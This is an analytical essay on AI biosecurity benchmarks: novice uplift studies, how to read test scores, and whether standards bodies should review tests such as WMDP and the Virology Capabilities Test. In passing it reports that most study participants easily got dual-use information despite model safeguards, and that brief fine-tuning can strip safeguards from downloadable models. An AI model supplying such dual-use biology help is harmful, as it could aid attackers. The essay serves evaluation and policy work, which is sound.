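Novices gain far more from AI when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

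| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Computer-based study (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Models | Mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Largely the same, with some older ones |
| What counted as success | A physical result that met a set standard | A correct answer or a working design on a computer |
| Effect of AI compared with the internet alone | About 1.4 times per task | 4.16 times the accuracy |
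| 95% interval | 0.74 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The two ratios measure different things in different groups of people, so the gap between them does not show exactly how much less AI helps with laboratory work than with answering questions. But the models were similar and both studies compared AI with the internet, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering a question and doing the work.

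The computer-based result is also less surprising because a novice who copies a model's answer to a test question gets the model's score, so the study partly measures the models again. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Officials may find it more useful that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, since a model's high score would matter less if it refused to provide that information.

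The results call for some caution because only ten people answered the written questions, taking turns with and without AI, while the other 47 worked on longer problems that involved coding. Several of the researchers also work for SecureBio, including Götting and Donoughe, who co-wrote the virology test, so the study is not an independent check on that test. The researchers who collected the data did not have the answers to SecureBio's private questions, which reduces the risk of bias.

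The second International AI Safety Report came out too early to include either study. Its claim that AI can provide substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone now looks well supported for planning and problem-solving on a computer, but unproven for laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues had called for larger studies, and the largest since then did not find a substantial benefit for laboratory work.

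Both studies were about novices. Experienced biologists can judge a model's answers and ask better questions, so they may gain more from it, but no known laboratory trial has tested this. After a pre-release model set new records on its question-and-answer tests, SecureBio concluded only that the potential of such models to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". This is a much weaker claim than saying the models had made an attack more likely.

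### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

If a model scores low on an easy test, evaluators can rule out a risk. A high score is not enough to establish that the risk exists, because a model with the basic knowledge may still lack something else that an attacker needs.

Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice attacker. The table below uses invented figures to show how a test result should change that estimate.

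| Kind of test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a harmless model passes | Estimate after a fail | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and some models still fail it | 98% | 70% | 1.6% | 26% |
| Saturated | 98% | 98% | 20% | 20% |
| Harder and more practical | 90% | 30% | 3.4% | 43% |

A pass on the easy test raises the estimate only slightly, from 20% to (0.20 × 0.98) ÷ (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.70), or about 26%. A fail would have lowered it to almost zero. Once a test is saturated, a pass doesn't change the estimate at all. A pass on the harder test raises it much more, though the model is still more likely than not to be harmless.

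The blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the kind of argument that easy tests produce. Some people point out that AI models score in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants, and others reply that this only shows recall of facts that anyone could have looked up. A higher score on the same test cannot settle that argument, because the critics dispute what the test measures.

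The word "saturated" can mislead because people use it to mean either that a model has passed the expert baseline or that a test no longer distinguishes between models. In 2025 Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because its model had passed the expert baseline. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. A test can still distinguish between models that outscore the experts, and even GPT-5.6 Sol gets close to half of the questions wrong.

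Where a test really is saturated, a citation could refer only to the questions that still separate models. Ellison and colleagues found such a group of questions in biology. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a forum article, applies the same statistical method to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict models' performance. A short list of informative questions could therefore replace a long test for ranking models, but it would not show that the top model could help an attacker.

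Low scores have limits too, and they matter for official texts that treat a poor result as reassuring:

- **The test may be harder than the task.** Virologists do their jobs while averaging 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model that scores 20% could still be useful to a novice.
- **The model may be able to look things up.** O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A low score without search tools does not rule out help from the same model with them, although a person could often do that search directly.
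- **Someone may retrain the model.** For models that anyone can download, O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training can undo most existing safeguards. Their filtered models held out for up to 10,000 steps, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with a passage containing the answer.

Under those conditions, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice to start with cheap tests is sound for weaker models, as long as testers give the models the tools that users will have.

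### From capability to risk

Even with solid evidence that a model helps novices, an official would not know how much it adds to the risk of an attack. The added risk depends on how many people try, how often they succeed with and without the model, and how much harm a success does. Suppose a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4. If one attempt in 100 would have succeeded without the model, this adds 4 successes per 1,000 attempts. If only one in 100,000 would have, the same multiplier adds 4 per million, which is a thousand times fewer.

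A test provides none of these numbers, so anyone who wants them has to rely on judgement. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* states that what rising benchmark scores mean for actual risk to society "remains unclear". It estimates the yearly deaths to expect from epidemics started by lone attackers, and six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the author's figures. Such estimates are uncertain, but they show assumptions that readers would have to make for themselves if they had only a test score.

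Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, urging policymakers to develop more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm and to test these under realistic conditions with proper controls. They advise against "relying on or mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor". This is a strong argument against a law that treats a WMDP score as a measure of risk, but a weaker one against using the score as an inexpensive first check, which only has to identify models that need no further testing.

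High scores are good evidence for one kind of official claim about risk, that a model's danger cannot be clearly ruled out. They remove one of the few easily obtained reasons for thinking a model safe. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help people make weapons, but it did not claim to have shown that the model could. Epoch AI found the evidence for real danger weak but considered the decision largely justified. The second International AI Safety Report attributes several developers' safeguards to the same uncertainty.

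## What review by a standards body involves, and the case for and against it

Peppin and colleagues advise against mandating unproven assessments, but that advice does not settle who should decide whether a hazardous-knowledge test is good enough. One candidate is a standards body, an organisation in which interested parties agree on technical rules under a fixed procedure. No standards body is known to have reviewed WMDP, LAB-Bench or the Virology Capabilities Test.

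### What counts as review

The US definition of a voluntary consensus process is in Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) policy on standards for federal agencies. OMB (2016) lists five features. The process must be open to interested parties, and no single interest may dominate it. It must follow due process, which requires published procedures, enough time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and a fair way of resolving conflicts. Participants must be able to appeal on procedural grounds. Decisions must be reached by consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

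OMB counts test methods as standards, so a question set with scoring rules could qualify. Agencies must normally prefer a consensus standard to one that the government writes for its own use. But if no suitable consensus standard exists, they may use another private standard, and OMB suggests considering those that are "widely utilized in the marketplace". In that case, an American agency could adopt the Virology Capabilities Test without any review by a standards body, and could cite the test's wide use as part of its justification.

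The circular also tells agencies that methods of measurement usually need less scrutiny if they are "primarily empirical in their formulation". That description would fit a procedure for measuring temperature better than a set of virology questions, whose authors had to judge what an attacker would need to know.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed six principles for developing international standards in 2000. Weiss (2016) lists them as openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence, and the development dimension. Coherence means avoiding duplicate or conflicting standards, and the development dimension means helping poorer countries take part. Weiss stresses that a standard counts as international because of how it was developed, whatever the body that developed it is called. By that reasoning, SecureBio could in principle run a qualifying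 process itself, and a government institute with "standards" in its name does not automatically run one.

The European route has a stronger legal effect. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard. A technical committee drafts it, and national standards bodies consult in their own countries and vote. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow this harmonised standard are then presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models. A standard that named a biology test would give companies a strong reason to run it, although they could still show compliance in other ways.

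### How long an ISO standard takes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national standards bodies. According to ISO, a project can start only if a majority of the committee's participating members approve the proposal and at least five actively support it and nominate experts. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training document from ISO's Norwegian member, Standards Norway, gives the usual times for the later stages.

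| Stage | What happens | Usual time for voting or translation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No ballot |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft and seek consensus; the committee can skip this stage | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry | ISO translates the draft, and national bodies vote on it | 8 weeks, then 12 weeks |
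| Approval | National bodies vote on a final text; ISO skips this stage by default | 8 weeks if held |
| Publication | ISO publishes the standard | No ballot |

Voting and translation alone take about 40 weeks. A project normally has up to 24 months to reach the enquiry stage and another 12 to reach publication, though the shortest path takes about nine months. ISO counts the time from when members approve the proposal. According to ISO's planning chart, a project that misses its limit dates may eventually be cancelled. To pass the enquiry vote, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative.

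If SecureBio had proposed the Virology Capabilities Test as a standard in April 2025, the month it reported o3's score, the standard would have been published in July 2028, after a three-month ballot and the full 36 months. The shortest path would have ended in April 2026, by which time the comparison with virologists could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

### What the three tests have had instead

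All three tests had some expert review, but their builders arranged it. The table compares that review with OMB's criteria and also covers two other kinds of scrutiny.

| Kind of scrutiny | WMDP | LAB-Bench | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone can read the published questions, but the builders chose the writers | Anyone can read about 80% of the questions; FutureHouse developed them in-house | Only approved users can see the full set; the builders chose the virologists |
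| Balance | More than 50 authors from universities, nonprofits and companies, with no known limit on any group | One nonprofit | Mainly two nonprofits, with help from 57 virologists |
| Due process and appeals | None known | None known | None known |
| Agreement on the questions | At least two experts from different organisations checked each one | FutureHouse made its own checks | Virologists validated them |
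| Peer review of the paper | Yes, for a machine-learning conference | None known | None known |
| Public comment on official guidance that cites the test | Yes, on the first draft of NIST's misuse guidelines | Yes, on the second draft | None, because no such guidance cites it |

WMDP comes closest to consensus review, because experts from different organisations had to look at each question. But nobody outside the project had a right to object or to have an objection answered.

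Public comment is a poor substitute for this review because it covers the official document, not the tests it cites. A virologist who thought a LAB-Bench question was wrong could have told the U.S. AI Safety Institute, but the institute could only have removed an endnote. It had no authority over the question. Agencies also handle comments differently. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page invited comments on the second misuse draft by e-mail or through a numbered docket on the government's regulations website. NIST later requested comments on its benchmark guidance but said it did not plan to publish them. Under OMB's criteria, participants in a consensus process should be able to see each other's objections.

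### What standards bodies had in hand in late 2026

NIST's main project in this area is NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. No final version is known, and the guide that the international network of government AI institutes published in July still linked to the January draft.

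NIST wrote the draft for technical staff who run tests. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft's advice, which includes recording whether a benchmark measures the thing of interest or only a proxy for it, reporting uncertainty, and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. If officials followed this advice when citing tests, they would have to include many of the qualifications missing from accounts of the 94% result. Neither Smith nor NIST's announcement mentions a biology test.

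In a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups welcomed NIST's attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and hoped it would expand the work. They published the letter themselves, so outsiders can read at least that part of the consultation.

Two related NIST documents are also about method. In NIST AI 800-3, NIST proposes a statistical model for estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores and tries it on 22 leading models and three general tests, none of which tests hazardous knowledge. NIST AI 200-2 helps organisations design assessments for their own purposes, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST (2026) took comments on NIST AI 200-2 from 7 August to 6 October. Because NIST wants organisations to build their own assessments, it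 seems unlikely to declare one nonprofit's test the national standard.

The institutes' July guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Kenya. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members and industry representatives worked towards a "preliminary consensus" (NIST, 2026). This was an agreement among invited participants, without the rights of appeal that OMB describes.

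In its guide, the network tells third-party evaluators to read test questions where possible, check whether a benchmark is saturated and consider whether models have been trained on it. The guide does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. Critics of biology tests disagree most with the tests' builders on those two matters, so an evaluator could follow the guide closely and still not know whether a model's WMDP score is evidence of how dangerous the model is.

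ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint AI committee called SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, and the committee has also worked on a series about testing AI systems. In Europe, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, has mainly worked on standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than for general-purpose models. Neither committee is known to have assessed a particular biology test or to have a proposal to do so. Their work, like NIST's, is about how people manage, run and report tests.

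The closest thing to official approval of a particular test is in chemistry. *FedScoop's Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, which had recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot train on it. DualChem shows that a government can help create a test of dangerous knowledge without any of the procedures in OMB's circular.

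### Two precedents

Standards bodies have dealt with biosecurity before. In 2009 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that make synthetic DNA, adopted a common protocol for screening orders. Members check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The following year the US government issued voluntary guidance on the same subject. In 2024 ISO included biosecurity screening in ISO 20688-2, a standard on the production and quality control of synthetic genes.

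The ISO standard came 15 years after the industry's protocol, and that delay was workable because the basic procedure did not go out of date. A company can screen orders under the same rules while it updates the list of sequences it looks for. Similarly, a standards body could set rules for building a biology test and let others write the questions.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) followed a faster route. It rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit them. An advisory council to the US president developed it and in 2005 handed it to FIRST, a nonprofit association of incident-response teams. NIST uses CVSS in its public database of software flaws. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, used ratings based on CVSS to set deadlines for federal agencies, which had 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems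 exposed to the internet and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. The nonprofit's score thus became a formal reference point in the sense used here, because the ratings determined which flaws agencies had to fix and by when.

| | DNA-synthesis screening | CVSS | Hazardous-knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked after it at first | An industry group | A nonprofit, after a government advisory council | Nonprofits, with companies and academics |
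| How officials took it up | Voluntary guidance, then an ISO standard | A NIST database, then deadlines for federal agencies | Citations, official testing and contracts |
| What stays fixed | The steps of the screening process | The formula, until a new version | The questions, until a new version |
| Does publication spoil it? | Not the procedure, though details of the screening could help evaders | No | Often, because models can learn the answers |

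CVSS gives some support to the view that a nonprofit can manage a standard without an ISO committee. Users found serious problems with the first version, and FIRST released a second in 2007, two years after taking over. It has revised the system several times since. But anyone can check a CVSS score by applying the public formula to a described flaw, and the public can't check a score on secret questions this way.

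The later history of CVSS also shows the risk of using severity as a proxy for the likelihood of attack. Attackers may ignore a severe flaw and exploit a moderate one every day. In 2021 CISA began requiring agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, partly because severity scores did not identify them. Careful maintenance of the formula could not have solved this, since CVSS was not built to predict attacks. A well-reviewed virology test would have a similar problem if officials treated its scores as estimates of the chance of an attack.

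### The case for review

Supporters of review need to show that officials rely on the tests enough for mistakes to matter, that the tests contain mistakes nobody has a duty to correct, and that a standards body would do better.

Official bodies rely on the three tests to a limited extent, and no known law requires any of them. But the AI Office's contractors are to include the Virology Capabilities Test in its evaluation framework, and benchmark scores can help a company qualify for an exemption from outside evaluation under the Code of Practice. A wrong answer key could affect both uses. The case for review is much weaker when a test is cited in an endnote to draft guidance, where an error would hardly affect anyone.

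The second premise is easier to defend. Because O'Brien and colleagues could download WMDP, they were able to find that models could answer many of its biology items without seeing the question, and they made two improved versions. Openness worked well here without a committee, but nobody can now say with authority which version an official should cite. A standards body with a maintenance process could withdraw the old questions or explain why it was keeping them, and critics could appeal if it ignored its own procedure. OMB's circular lists how a standards body maintains its standards among the factors agencies should weigh when choosing a standard.

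At present, each party can shift responsibility for the test to another. NIST disclaims endorsement, the International AI Safety Report relies on a published paper, and the test's builders can reply that they warned readers about the limits of the score. A standards body would have to answer objections to the test. It would still be a private organisation that voters cannot remove, so review would improve accountability for the test questions more than for the policies built on them.

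Independence is the most complicated reason for review because the same people and funders turn up in several places:

- Yoshua Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code of Practice. The two documents are therefore not fully separate judgements about AI risk, though neither role gave him an obvious stake in a particular biology test.
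- Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, and two other authors of the virology test worked on Zhang and colleagues' uplift study. All three informally reviewed the second International AI Safety Report.
- SecureBio helped build two of the tests and works both for AI companies and for public bodies that assess their models.
- Open Philanthropy has supported work at FutureHouse, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety.

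Such overlaps are natural in a small field, but they make agreement less informative. If a test paper, a report and an uplift study all describe the virology test as a good measure, a reader might count three independent endorsements even though the same two or three people worked on all three.

A balance rule could help. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2021), no interest category has traditionally been allowed more than one third of the seats on a body that writes safety-related standards. For other standards, no category may have a majority. Under the one-third limit, AI developers and test builders could each hold at most five seats on a 15-member committee. The rule's effect would depend heavily on who defined the categories. If the committee counted nonprofit test builders, academic virologists and policy researchers as three separate interests, people with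 close ties to each other could still fill most of the seats.

### The case against review

The first objection is that the process is slow, which is close to decisive when the standard would cover a particular set of questions. WMDP had little room left to distinguish leading models 13 months after its release, and a harder version of LAB-Bench replaced the original in less than two years. An ordinary ISO project for either test would have finished after the test had stopped being useful. The Virology Capabilities Test has lasted better, since GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only about 54%, but a committee that began work in 2025 could not have known which test would stay useful.

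Speed matters less for rules about how to make a test. A requirement that experts from different organisations check each question would be as sensible in 2028 as in 2025. So would a rule that test builders see whether the right answers can be guessed from the options alone, which would have exposed WMDP's flaw before publication.

The need for secrecy is a harder problem. In an open process, people in many countries see the drafts, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A leaked question can spoil the test and, in the worst case, help an attacker. Under American rules, as OMB explains, a standard that an agency incorporates into a regulation must be reasonably available to the "class of persons affected". If a regulation required the Virology Capabilities Test, that class would include the developers whose models take it, who above all should not have the answers. An agency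 might meet this requirement by publishing the scoring rules and a description of the questions while a tester kept the questions secret, but it would have to persuade the Office of the Federal Register that this was enough.

Qualified reviewers are also scarce. SecureBio and its partners used 57 virologists to develop their test, so many of the people best able to review it have already worked on it. Others work for AI companies or for the institutes that use it. ISO would need at least five national bodies to support a proposal and nominate experts. The shortage may be less severe than this suggests, because a reviewer does not have to know both virology and language models. Practising virologists could check the answers while statisticians checked the scoring and the human comparison. Neither group could say much about what attackers need to know, and assessing that may require officials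 with access to intelligence.

Sceptics also worry that the companies whose models are tested would dominate the committee. Large developers can pay staff to attend years of meetings, and OMB recognises that fees and modes of participation can keep out small firms and public-interest groups. A developer might push for an easy test, or for a slow process that delays any test.

A dispute over tests of anti-malware software shows how this can go wrong. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose main members included the security company Symantec, writes standards for testing security products. NSS Labs, a company that tested such products, sued under competition law. AMTSO argued that a statute protecting standards developers shielded it from automatic liability. In June 2019 the US Department of Justice intervened to oppose dismissing those claims (Contreras, 2019). It argued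 that whether AMTSO qualified for the protection was a question of fact, since the statute requires openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The same question would arise for any body that AI developers set up to approve tests of their own models, because calling an organisation a standards body does not prove that it meets those criteria.

Developers already influence the tests without a standards body. They fund some test development through the AI Safety Fund, buy licences and decide which results to put in their system cards. Scale AI helped to make WMDP and then DualChem, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A consensus process would at least record who took part and give opponents a right to object. Concern about company influence is therefore a reason to enforce balance in that process, but only a weak reason to keep the present arrangement.

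Review is more worthwhile the more an official text depends on a test. Requiring it for a test that guidance mentions only as an example would delay useful guidance for little benefit. If a law attached a penalty to a score, the affected companies would have good reason to demand a right to challenge the questions, and the public to demand that those companies not write them.

### Routes between no review and full review

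A standards body could begin by approving the procedure for making and maintaining a test. The DNA-screening precedent supports this. NIST AI 800-2 already covers how to run tests and report results, but a standard for building them is missing. Such a standard could require test builders to publish how they chose their experts, how many people took part in the human comparison, the results of answer-only checks and who paid for the work. A regulator could then ask developers to use a test that meets the standard and let them choose which one.

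Versioning takes little effort and would solve a smaller problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three-part version numbers. The first number changes with a significant redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with corrections. Removing 405 biology questions from WMDP would clearly be a significant redesign. In O'Brien and colleagues' results, the same unfiltered model scored 52.8% on all the questions and 43.2% on the remaining ones. If a rule called for more testing above 50%, the model's score on the old version would trigger that testing, but its score on the new version would not. An official text that attaches any consequence to a score therefore has to name the version, and officials should reconsider the threshold whenever the first number changes. OMB already encourages agencies to refer to the same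 version of a standard and to keep references in regulations up to date.

Expiry dates would deal with saturation. An official could state that a citation lapses after a year unless the agency renews it. A date is easy to apply, but it may come too late if models improve suddenly. The citation could instead lapse based on scores, for example once the best new model no longer beats the best model from a year earlier by more than the likely measurement error.

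On the Virology Capabilities Test, the pre-release GPT-5.5 beat the year-old o3 by 8.2 points, slightly more than two standard errors (about 7.8 points), so the test would narrowly have avoided lapsing. If the trigger had compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which were only about two points apart, the test would have lapsed. Because the result depends on which models are compared, an agency should choose them before anyone sees the scores. A lapse would also be ambiguous, because scores can stop rising either when models' progress in virology slows or when a test becomes uninformative.

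A new NIST program partly addresses the secrecy problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes the program, announced in July 2026, in which outside experts give NIST their own data and tasks, and developers submit models for testing. NIST runs the tests on data that developers do not see and reports scores on common measures. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A hazardous-knowledge test would fit the format, though it would need stricter security. The format keeps questions out of training data and lets a public body control the scoring. It would not show that the questions are good, because the outside experts supply them.

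The remaining option is an independent audit, in which people with no financial tie to the test's builder or to AI companies inspect a restricted test under a duty of confidentiality. They could check a random sample of the questions. If 15 of the 322 questions on the Virology Capabilities Test were faulty, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 4% chance of including none of them. Auditors who found no faults in such a sample could therefore be fairly confident that less than 5% of the test was wrong, provided they could recognise faulty questions. They could publish the number of questions checked, the share on which they disagreed with the answer key, and their own funding, without revealing any question.

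An audit like this could be finished in weeks and repeated for each major version. SecureBio already allows regulators and approved researchers to see the dataset, so the AI Office could commission one without changing the test's access rules. The Office should choose auditors from outside its own consortium, because SecureBio is a partner in it. The auditors could establish whether the test's answers are right and its human comparison is fair. Only more trials like Hong and colleagues' could settle whether a high score means that a novice would get further in a laboratory with a model's help.
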